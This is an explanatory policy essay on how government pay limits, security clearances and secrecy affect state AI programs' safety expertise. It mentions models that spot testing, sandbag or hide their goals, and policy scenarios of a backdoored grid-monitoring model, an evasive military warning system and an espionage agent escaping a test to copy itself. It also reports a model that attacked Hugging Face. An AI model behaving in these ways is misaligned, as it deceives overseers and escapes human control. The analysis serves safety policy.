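# The technical talent gap between governments and frontier AI labs, and what it means for safety

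## What is the talent gap, and why might it affect safety?

The talent gap is the difference in number and skill between the technical staff of a state AI program and that of frontier AI labs. A state AI program is a government effort to build, take over or test advanced AI. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments pay less than these labs, require many recruits to hold a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), and ask for work that some researchers refuse to do. A state program might therefore start without many of the people who know the technology best.

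Some people who worry about AI expect a program without enough experts to make a catastrophic mistake, while others expect this shortage to slow the program so much that it never builds anything dangerous. The 2024 post *AI regulation is unsafe* warns that the risk of AI systems acting against human interests may grow "if governments are less interested or skilled in AI safety techniques", but also predicts that government control would slow AI progress overall. The post doesn't weigh these effects against each other. It discounts the slowdown on the grounds that government control would favor military and surveillance uses over others.

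### Alignment expertise and capability expertise

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. Alignment expertise is the skill to prevent, detect and correct unintended goals or behavior, while capability expertise is the skill to make AI systems more powerful. The two overlap, but a program can have plenty of one and too little of the other.

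Making a training run more efficient is a typical capability task. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to improve its outputs. An engineer might change how thousands of chips share the computation, or change the mix of training text, then test the change on a small model by comparing how far the error falls with and without it for the same amount of computing. If the idea is bad, the test usually reveals it, and the lab loses time and money.

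One alignment task is finding out why a model behaves differently when someone tests it. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in every test but then help a customer who asks for much the same thing. A researcher first has to establish that the difference is real, for instance by comparing the model's responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in how much they look like a test. The researcher then has to find out which cue matters, how the model represents it internally, and what in training rewarded the difference. The researcher needs these answers to choose a fix with confidence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites evidence that models can distinguish testing from deployment, which would let them underperform on purpose or conceal their goals. It also warns that hastily patching bad behavior can reinforce it.

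A failed efficiency idea is usually easy to recognize, but a failed alignment fix can look like a success because the model passes the test. A team short of skilled staff would therefore tend to notice its capability problems sooner than its alignment problems, though some misbehavior is obvious to any user and some training bugs stay hidden for a long time.

A government that hires good machine-learning researchers may still lack alignment expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse advises against treating a general publication record in machine learning as a qualification to assess the risks of frontier models. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Knowing these terms is a weak measure of skill, and a strong engineer could learn them quickly. Still, a government that counts its machine-learning PhDs would learn little about its ability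 to do the testing described above.

### Three roles for the state

The effects of the gap depend on what the state is trying to do. The most demanding role is building a model in-house, as advocates of "public AI" propose for the United States. They expect a government team to rely on "more affordable mission-driven staff". *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) replies that no such staff exist in this field, since the people who do this work at the leading labs are very expensive by a taxpayer's standards. A state that builds its own model needs both kinds of expertise from the beginning. The most direct effect of a shortage here would be to slow the work, because a state without capable engineers could not build a model powerful enough for mishandling to be a concern.

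Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires. The act might also let the government take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far these powers extend. *Soft Nationalization* describes a single government-led project as legally, politically and practically unlikely, and predicts increasing government control over labs that remain private.

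In either version, the state gets access to a powerful model that others built, so its own weakness in capability work would not hold the program back at first. The outcome depends on whether the lab's staff stay and whether the officials above them can tell good advice from bad.

The third role is testing or overseeing private models. Existing examples are CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (successor to the US AI Safety Institute, and called CAISI until autumn 2026), and UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests and researches advanced AI for the British government. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026 also fits this role, since Financial Express describes it as a body that will coordinate policy and report on risks, with no laboratory of its own. Overseers need less capability expertise than builders, but they need enough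 alignment expertise to notice when a test result is misleading. If they lack it, their work reassures the public without good reason, and the labs continue at their own speed unless the law requires approval before a release.

A government can also move from monitoring AGI development to running it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* describes a scenario in which officials go to the leading labs, ask informally to follow their progress, and take fuller control once AGI looks close. The staff recruited to monitor the labs would then have to help run the project, perhaps at short notice.

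### From hiring rules to risk

The argument linking pay and security clearances to catastrophe starts with hiring. These constraints affect who works for the state, and therefore how competent its program is. Competence affects how fast the program moves and how likely it is to make a serious error at each step. People disagree about the effect on safety because a less competent program moves more slowly but is more likely to make such errors.

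The earlier steps in the argument are also uncertain. A salary limit might keep out the best-paid researchers, but the government could still hire others who are just as able and care more about public service. A small team might be excellent at testing models but unable to train a frontier model. Competence also depends on how the state lets people work once it has hired them. Secret programs use compartmentalization, which limits each cleared person to the information their task requires. An alignment researcher who isn't allowed to see how colleagues trained a model lacks part of the evidence, however skilled they are. An AI project's performance also depends a good deal on how well its managers decide which results to believe, whom to promote, and when to abandon a research direction.

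A slow American program could also shrink the country's lead over China and so add to the pressure to cut corners. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats the size of that lead as the main influence on how hard the United States races, because a larger lead gives it more room to go slowly later. Forethought also lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons a single US project might lose speed. It is unclear whether the added pressure would outweigh the direct benefit of going slowly, and the answer depends heavily on how China responds.

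### Tacit knowledge, and why holding the weights is not enough

A government that acquires a model's weights instead of hiring experts can run the model, given enough computing power, but judging the model is harder. Much of the skill needed is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which papers, code and model files do not convey.

The best-known argument for the importance of tacit knowledge comes from nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on knowledge embodied in people. It concludes that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, become uninvented, and developing them again would partly resemble reinventing them.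 Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition includes knowledge that could be written down but never has been.

The secret Nth Country Experiment is a well-known case against the claim about tacit knowledge. The Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California recruited three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information, and asked for a credible bomb design. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. But they produced a design on paper, not a working device, so the experiment limits the claim without refuting it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists what a state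 needs for a bomb, including specialists and institutions able to manage a large construction project as well as uranium or plutonium.

Model weights don't fit this comparison well. They are more like a finished bomb than a blueprint, because someone who has them can use the model without being able to build another. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore less of a barrier to using a powerful model than to building one, though it still makes it harder to know whether the model is safe to use.

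Two recent papers on software suggest what kinds of knowledge written records leave out. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a reader cannot determine from a machine-learning paper alone. Readers can recover some of these decisions from the code of related papers. Others require running the code and watching what happens, for example to judge from training logs whether an implementation is correct. *PRAXIS* (2026) reports that AI coding agents struggled to learn a code base's unwritten constraints by reading it but could learn them through development work. Both papers propose automated ways to recover such knowledge, so it may not remain known only to the people who developed it. Neither tested a human team that inherits a frontier model.

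Such a team might receive the model's weights and the lab's standard safety tests, run the tests, and find that the model passes. The people who trained the model might distrust that result because they remember an earlier version that passed the same tests and then misbehaved in ordinary use. The new team wouldn't know about the earlier version, so it would have no reason to doubt the score.

### The two conclusions

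One argument is that low competence makes a state program reckless, because a state can acquire powerful AI without the skill to handle it. It can buy chips, compel companies and take possession of weights, but learning to judge whether a model is safe takes longer, and mistakes may stay hidden until the model is in use. Secrecy and centralization also remove people who might catch those mistakes. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Forethought expects a single project to face fewer outsiders with the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. One reader commenting on a forum copy of the essay predicts that the president would choose a leader who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. A full staff of alignment researchers would not remove that fear, which is about political appointments.

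The argument that low competence makes a program safe rests on the claim that dangerous AI is hard to build. A team that cannot keep good engineers will waste computing power, follow poor research directions and reach dangerous capability late or never. Another commenter calls this slowdown the most important consideration the essay missed, writing that centralization "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress", which would leave more time to solve alignment. He cites fusion research as a precedent where, in his account, funding was concentrated on one reactor design and progress became very slow. Others in the thread replied that the real obstacle was the materials available at the time, and that the difficulty of fusion may have led to the centralization.

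One of the essay's authors granted that the position was reasonable but did not want bureaucracy that slows everything and lowers competence indiscriminately. Slowing down deliberately is different, because an incompetent program might be slow for years and still fail to stop when stopping mattered. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a temporary monopoly partly so that the developer can slow down during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI.

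A made-up example shows why the direction of the total effect is hard to guess. Suppose each major training run has a chance p of ending in disaster, and a team completes n runs before some fixed date. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A skilled team with p = 2% and n = 10 faces about an 18% risk. A weaker team that errs twice as often and works half as fast, with p = 4% and n = 5, faces almost the same risk, about 18.5%. But if the weaker team continues past that date until it has completed ten runs, its risk rises to about 34%. Working slowly then helps only if, in the extra time, the project stops or somebody learns how to make each run safer.

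## How far do pay scales and hiring rules keep AI researchers out of government?

Whether a state program would have the weaker team in that example depends first on whom a government can hire. US law limits what most agencies can pay, whatever a candidate could earn elsewhere.

### How US federal pay works

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay table with 15 grades and ten steps in each grade. The grade depends on how demanding the job is, and employees move up the steps with time and acceptable performance. The government adds a locality payment, a percentage that varies with the local labor market. For 2026 the president raised base pay by 1% and left the locality percentages unchanged, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (2025), a notice to agencies from Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The locality payment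 is 33.94% in the Washington area (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-DCB*) and 46.34% in the San Francisco Bay Area (FEDweek, *Salary Table 2026-SF*).

According to OPM's published rates, a GS-13 in Washington earns between $121,785 and $158,322, and a GS-14 between $143,913 and $187,093. A GS-15, the highest grade, starts at $169,279 and reaches $197,200 at step 6. The last four steps bring no raise, because GS pay with locality may not exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for top officials. Without that cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000 in Washington and about $240,000 in San Francisco. The cap therefore reduces pay most in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

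Agencies can pay somewhat more for a small class of senior scientific and professional posts. Kupor's memo gives a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for these posts, with a lower maximum of $209,600 if the agency's appraisal system is not certified. Total annual pay, including bonuses, may not exceed $253,100, or $292,300 for senior staff under a certified system. People with basic pay of $197,220 or more also face restrictions on what they may do after leaving government, which matters to anyone who expects to return to a lab.

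### UK AISI's salaries

The British government gets around its own pay scale with a technical allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, is an advert for researchers to attack the monitoring systems that labs use to catch misbehaving models. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, a £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The employer also puts 28.97% of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level. The institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for people who study misalignment, lists the same salary range.

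Pay at the AI Security Institute does not seem to have kept up with a fast-moving market. The institute's *Research Manager* (2025) offered £105,000 to £115,000 for a post in alignment, the same band as the third of its five advertised levels in 2026.

### What a lab researcher would give up

Labs pay employees in salary and equity, which means shares, or rights to shares, that vest (become the employee's to keep) only after a set period. The value of the equity depends on the value of the company. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was targeting more than $1 trillion. One millionth of a $2 trillion company is worth $2 million, or about ten years of pay at the GS cap. An employee who joined when the company was worth far less could hold a stake that size from an ordinary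 offer.

Labs rarely publish individual equity grants, so the lab figures in the following example are assumptions. Suppose a senior alignment researcher earns a $400,000 salary and receives equity worth $600,000 a year when granted, and that the exchange rate is $1.35 to the pound.

| Government post | Yearly pay | Lab salary alone | Lab salary plus equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, top level | $196,000 | 2.0 times | 5.1 times |
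| US GS-15 at the cap | $197,200 | 2.0 times | 5.1 times |
| US senior scientific post, maximum | $228,000 | 1.8 times | 4.4 times |

Counting UK AISI's pension contribution lowers its ratio to about 4.4. The right-hand column is the table's least stable. The lab pays about 11 times the GS cap if the shares triple in value after the grant, and twice the cap if they become worthless. On the original assumptions, a person who spends two years in a GS-15 post at the cap gives up about $1.6 million before tax.

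In 2025, newspapers reported some offers of about $100 million over four years. That is $25 million a year, or 127 times the GS cap. Very few people receive packages that large, and a government could staff a good testing team without hiring any of those people.

### The exceptions

Several rules let agencies depart from ordinary hiring. Most of them make hiring faster and leave the pay ceiling where it was.

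OPM can set special pay rates for occupations or places where agencies struggle to recruit. It generally raised these rates by 1% for 2026. Federal law caps special rates at the same Level IV limit, so they can help an agency hire a junior engineer but add nothing for a GS-15 already at the cap.

Agencies may fill jobs in the excepted service without the usual competition. Under Schedule A, one part of that service, they don't have to rate and rank every applicant. Ordinary competitive hiring takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Schedule A can shorten that, but it doesn't raise the salary, and the agency still has to find the money and complete the background checks.

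CAISI can also use direct-hire authority because its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a severe shortage of candidates. Under CAISI's vacancy notice for people who evaluate AI models, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, applicants who meet the minimum requirements go straight to the selecting official, and the usual preference for military veterans doesn't apply. NIST uses its own pay-for-performance system instead of GS grades.

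The post is less secure than most government jobs. The appointment may be extended up to four years, and NIST may impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person advances the public interest. A researcher with a permanent job at a lab might mind that uncertainty as much as the salary. The recruit must also pass a drug test and file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting.

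Fixed-term programs take in larger groups. The AI Talent Surge under President Biden hired around 250 people in the year starting October 2023, and the US Digital Corps, an early-career program, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. When the Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026, Kupor said that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

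The US Tech Force is much bigger. OPM launched it in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms. The expected pay was $150,000 to $200,000, mostly at grades GS-13 and GS-14 (Fortune, 2025). The Pentagon added its own branch, the "War Force", in June 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

OPM found candidates much faster than agencies could take them on. By mid-April it had sent agencies the names of more than 700 vetted candidates. The first two lists held 353 for software engineering and 201 for data science, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In May the program's director said in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* that about 200 people had been hired but only about 10 had started work. Shortly before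 the program's first anniversary, about 500 people were at work, half the original goal.

Officials who deal with Tech Force describe obstacles that have little to do with salary. In FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, the Energy Department's chief information officer points to lengthy onboarding, and the director of a federal cloud-security program blames veterans' preference. Agencies also have to pay for the fellows from their own budgets. The Presidential Management Fellows program, an earlier fellowship with a similar design, lost half its finalists over ten years because no agency hired them or they took other work first.

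Even at full size, the Tech Force would add little alignment expertise. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the program's projects lean toward modernizing old government systems, and that its list of project types doesn't include evaluating frontier models. The government has also lost more than 16,500 IT staff since President Trump took office in 2025, so 500 recruits would replace about 3% of them.

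The program also lets partner companies, including OpenAI, lend experienced managers, which could matter more for labs. These managers take unpaid leave but keep the unvested stock they have already earned, which removes much of the cost of working in government for a while. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved the arrangement, and in May 2026 about 15 managers were in the pipeline. But conflict-of-interest rules bar officials from decisions that could benefit them financially, so the arrangement is hardest to use for the staff needed to oversee frontier labs. Someone who tests a lab's new model while owning shares in that lab stands to gain if the model passes, whereas holding AI stock would probably cause little trouble for someone modernizing a housing database.

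### Hiring in a crisis

Months-long hiring delays would do the most harm in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and partners including the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the US government could bring in outside experts quickly. It draws on interviews with practitioners and an analysis of federal hiring rules.

The report describes seven hypothetical crises that could occur within two to five years. In the two defense crises, a company's model works out secrets about American spy satellites from public information, and a military warning system skips the required check by two human analysts and hides its reasoning when officials question it. In the two cyber crises, a foreign state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure, and an American AI agent built for espionage escapes from a test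 and copies itself across the internet. The other three involve biological and chemical weapons. Hackers publish the stolen weights of a model with strong biological design skills, an attacker uses a jailbroken model to create a pathogen, and a drug-discovery agent designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

The backdoor case is one of two that the report describes in detail. Regional grid operators rely on a model to watch for cyberattacks. Power flow begins to show small, unexplained changes, but the model's output shows no threat, and it no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. The security team finds no malware. Shutting the model down would disrupt essential operations, and leaving it on may help the attacker. The operators need someone who can search the model itself for a hidden trigger, a skill that ordinary cybersecurity staff may not have.

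The scenarios are informed guesses without probabilities. The escape from a test is the closest to a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

Even the expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and security clearances can add to that. Each route also has a gap:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff and share the cost with their employer. It excludes for-profit companies, and therefore the frontier labs.
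- Expert and consultant appointments are open to lab employees but forbid them to do work that regular agency staff already do.
- Schedule A allows a wider range of work. It has no way for the employer to share the cost, so the recruit may have to accept the whole pay cut.

The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods as special government employees. They would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could host the corps.

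A reserve gives the government people with current knowledge without keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector salaries, which would be unaffordable and probably impossible under the pay ceilings, according to the report. But it depends on the labs' cooperation, and a lab may be dealing with the same crisis and want to keep its best people at work there. Reservists could help a government through the first weeks after it took over a lab's project, but a program that builds or oversees models needs skilled staff every day.

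### Is pay what decides it?

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that recruiting for government is difficult. He said it is even harder to recruit experts who test and evaluate models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants an organization that can bring in talented people for "tours of duty", and he told the committee that this requires resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

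He is right about the money, because lifting the pay cap alone would achieve little for an agency with CAISI's budget of $10 million a year. At the $1 million pay package assumed above, ten researchers would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for computing time.

Still, the Tech Force's 700 vetted candidates suggest that for young engineers the larger problem is inside the agencies. Engineers early in their careers give up less by accepting Tech Force pay because they have no large equity grants to lose. The 700 candidates are much weaker evidence about senior alignment researchers, who are few and have far more to give up.

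UK AISI is better evidence on that group. Its Control Red Team belongs to a larger red team of about a dozen people who have spent two years breaking the safeguards of frontier models, on salaries that top out at roughly the US GS cap. A single lab would find it hard to match what the institute offers them: they can test models from several developers before release, see how rival labs monitor their systems, publish their work and brief the prime minister's office. The institute can also hire people of any nationality, which widens the pool of candidates. A job advert presents the work at its best, and this one leaves out how many strong candidates turned the institute down. But it does show that a government can assemble a specialized team without matching lab pay.

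Money doesn't always keep people at a lab either. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about where the industry was heading, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity by leaving. He had worked there for four months and left two months before his stock would have begun to vest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which must have made the decision easier. He left to speak out rather than to work for the government. Researchers who put safety ahead of money can also choose a university or a nonprofit, where the pay may be modest too but they don't have to join the civil service.

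Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, chose to join the government but was out within days. The Commerce Department picked him in April 2026 to lead CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article based on anonymous sources, says Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. Fall resigned after a few months, and the center still had no permanent director by November, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

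Pay had nothing to do with Burns's departure. A lab researcher considering the same move now has to allow for the chance that they will give up their unvested stock and then lose the government job within a week because the political mood changed.

There is little evidence on how long such people stay or where they go next. The programs assume short stays. Most Tech Force recruits are expected to stay two years, and the partner companies have promised to consider them for jobs afterward. Short terms keep a government's knowledge current, but people leave soon after they have learned how an agency works. An agency that oversees the labs may also hesitate to antagonize them if its staff expect to apply for jobs there next.

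Lab staff who take a large pay cut to join a government testing team for its mission probably care more about safety than their colleagues do. An engineer who mainly enjoys making models more capable has less reason to leave a lab with more chips and better pay. If so, pay ceilings keep more capability experts than alignment experts out of government, and they hurt a state that wants to build its own model more than one that wants to test other people's.

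## How do clearances and secrecy change who does safety work, and how?

A researcher who accepts a government salary still can't work on a classified project without a security clearance. The vetting delays some recruits and shuts others out. Secrecy also limits what those who get in can learn from colleagues and who can check their work.

### How a Top Secret clearance works

To get a US security clearance, a person must be sponsored for a job that needs one, by either an agency or a company that already does classified work. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a company also needs its own clearance before it can access classified information, and it can't nominate itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, also examines the company's foreign ownership, so a lab with large foreign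 investors should expect questions about them.

The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, money, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview employers, neighbors and friends. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological exam.

In the next stage, adjudication, officials weigh the findings against 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as debt, drug use and foreign influence. A favorable decision makes the person eligible for access, but they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the specific information. The most sensitive intelligence requires a further approval for each compartment.

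Official figures for how long a clearance takes differ a good deal, mostly because they count different people. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers the whole executive branch. It reports an average of 148 days in the first quarter of 2026 for the highest-risk national security positions, which include those needing Top Secret, and projects 146 days for the second quarter, against a target of 75. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, but they are a big improvement on the 220 days of summer 2025. Before that, waits had been growing for years. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

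ClearanceJobs reports that the latest DCSA average for contractor clearances is 243 days. Starting the case takes the sponsor and candidate 20 days, the investigation takes 97, and adjudication takes 126. This average includes slow cases but excludes the many military recruits who, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), make the government-wide figures so different. It is probably the better guide for lab employees who would work on a classified project from inside their company. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* gives an average of nine to twelve months for people joining an intelligence agency, and says that already having a clearance may not speed up the process.

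Some candidates give up before their vetting is finished. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many otherwise qualified people have passed up government work to avoid being vetted. A researcher with a standing offer from a lab can easily take that job instead.

### Who can't apply

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, restricts clearances to US citizens, so even long-term permanent residents don't qualify. An agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's home country. For contractors, this limited access stops at the Secret level. The exception might let a British specialist help with part of a project, but it would do almost nothing for a Chinese citizen, and it wouldn't let any foreigner work as an ordinary member of a Top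 Secret team.

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the newest count of leading AI researchers, gives some idea of how many people this rule excludes. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published it in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in machine learning. Based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees, 57% of these researchers come from China and 13% from the United States. By current workplace, 41% are in China and 34% in the United States.

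The study continues a series by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the Chinese share rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, so the US government has been able to clear a shrinking share of the pool.

An American program would realistically recruit from researchers who already work in the United States. The Carnegie sample includes about 3,500 of them, and only 34% took their first degree in the country, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. A separate analysis by The Economist, published in Spanish as La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, found that about 35% of authors at US institutions took their first degree in China, and the same share took theirs in the United States.

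The 66% figure is an unreliable estimate of how many of these researchers are ineligible, because an undergraduate degree only shows where someone studied at about age 20. Many people who then moved to the United States have since become citizens. They may also have stayed for good. La Nación's article cites a Carnegie researcher's finding that 87% of a sample of Chinese-born authors who lived in the United States in 2019 still worked there in 2025. Some errors go the other way. MacroPolo (2019) called its own proxy imperfect because it counts someone born in China who went to college in America as American.

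Census data in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026) imply that 52% of China-born workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were US citizens in 2023, as were 41% of those born in India. These workers include nurses, technicians and people who immigrated decades ago. The shares are probably lower among AI researchers, who are younger on the whole and many of whom are still on their first visa. Temporary visa holders earned 58% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025).

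A Top Secret requirement probably excludes between a third and a half of the leading AI researchers who live in the United States. This rough estimate depends on how many of those with a foreign first degree are citizens. If 40% to 50% are, in line with the census figures, then 33% to 40% of all leading researchers in the country would be ineligible. If only a quarter are, because they are younger, the share rises to about 50%. Worldwide, only about a fifth of the sample would meet the citizenship rule, though most of the others were never likely to work for the US government.

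The estimate is less reliable for alignment researchers at frontier labs. The NeurIPS sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, and none of these counts separates alignment researchers from other machine learning researchers. The evidence from individual labs is mixed. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but those contributors included marketing and design staff. A leaked list of Meta's superintelligence team suggested that half of its researchers came from China.

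Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance. Under the foreign influence guideline, officials consider close ties to people abroad, so a naturalized American with parents in Beijing can expect more questions and may be refused.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization limits what each cleared staff member knows, so one spy or careless talker can reveal only a little. It can also hide a danger from the people most exposed to it.

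The physicist Richard Feynman described such a case in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. During the Second World War he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The uranium for the bomb came from plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In Feynman's account, the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not exactly how the bomb worked, the workers below them didn't know what they were making, and the Army wanted to keep it that way.

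Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, went to Oak Ridge to fix a problem with measuring the product. He saw men wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. Nobody there knew that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. In water, a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction. The reaction wouldn't explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill everyone nearby.

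Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large lot of material in one room but not a second lot on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass through the wall between them.

Feynman insisted on explaining the physics instead of handing over a list of rules, because he didn't think people could follow the rules reliably without understanding them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him that if the Army objected, he should say the laboratory could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how it worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers at Oak Ridge then formed groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant that would handle the purified material.

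Feynman was a practiced storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so retelling may have changed the dialogue. The policy he describes was real. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). The physics is also correct. A bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction, but a water solution surrounded by more water needs less than one kilogram.

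Los Alamos's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), a history of accidental chain reactions, records none at Oak Ridge during the war but one at the site's Y-12 plant in June 1958. Enriched uranium solution leaked through pipework into a drum that workers were using to collect water, and the reaction irradiated eight people. The plant's staff knew about the hazard by then, so Feynman's lecture to the engineers was necessary but did not permanently prevent accidents.

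### The same problem in alignment research

The Army's safety limit was correct for dry metal but badly wrong for solutions, and the people who relied on it could not tell. AI safety tests can have the same weakness. A model may behave well when it answers single questions but badly when it runs for hours with access to a company's network. Suppose a research team in a classified program discovers this and restricts the finding because an enemy could use it to sabotage the model. Without either team breaking a rule, a team in another compartment could then receive only the test score and put the model to work on a long task.

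At Oak Ridge, someone already understood the danger and only had to pass the knowledge on. In alignment, the worse case may be a problem nobody has found yet, and secrecy reduces the number of people who might find it. If each independent reader has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in a safety argument, three cleared readers will catch it 27% of the time and twenty readers 88% of the time. Real reviewers share many blind spots, so additional readers help less than this. An outsider who can't run the model may also be much less likely to spot a flaw than an insider who can, but a classified program can't easily ask outsiders to look.

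Secrecy also makes research harder to replicate. When researchers publish a way to detect deception in a model, other groups can try it on different models and report where it fails. Inside a classified program, another group would need clearances, access to the same compartment, and computing power on an approved network. Managers might reasonably decide to spend the money on something new instead.

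Secrecy also limits publishing, which is a large part of researchers' reward. Academic and many industry careers depend on published work, and people with access to compartmented intelligence must submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner predicting that US limits on publishing would lead "some significant number of researchers to choose a different place to work". Her prediction is an informed guess about AI research in general, but it seems plausible for alignment, where many researchers want other developers to adopt their methods.

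The post argues that states should publish their alignment methods and keep only capability research secret. It says alignment methods don't help anyone train a bigger model, so a country can publish them to make its rivals' systems safer without giving away an advantage. It acknowledges that some techniques help with both alignment and capabilities, and suggests removing the parts that matter for capabilities.

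A rival would gain more than this implies. An army that can trust its AI agents can give them more to do, so a method that makes agents reliable has military value even if it doesn't make them more intelligent. Publishing the details of a test can also spoil it, since they may end up in a later model's training data. The case for publishing is stronger for general methods and warnings about failures than for the exact tests that a program relies on.

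### What secrecy might protect

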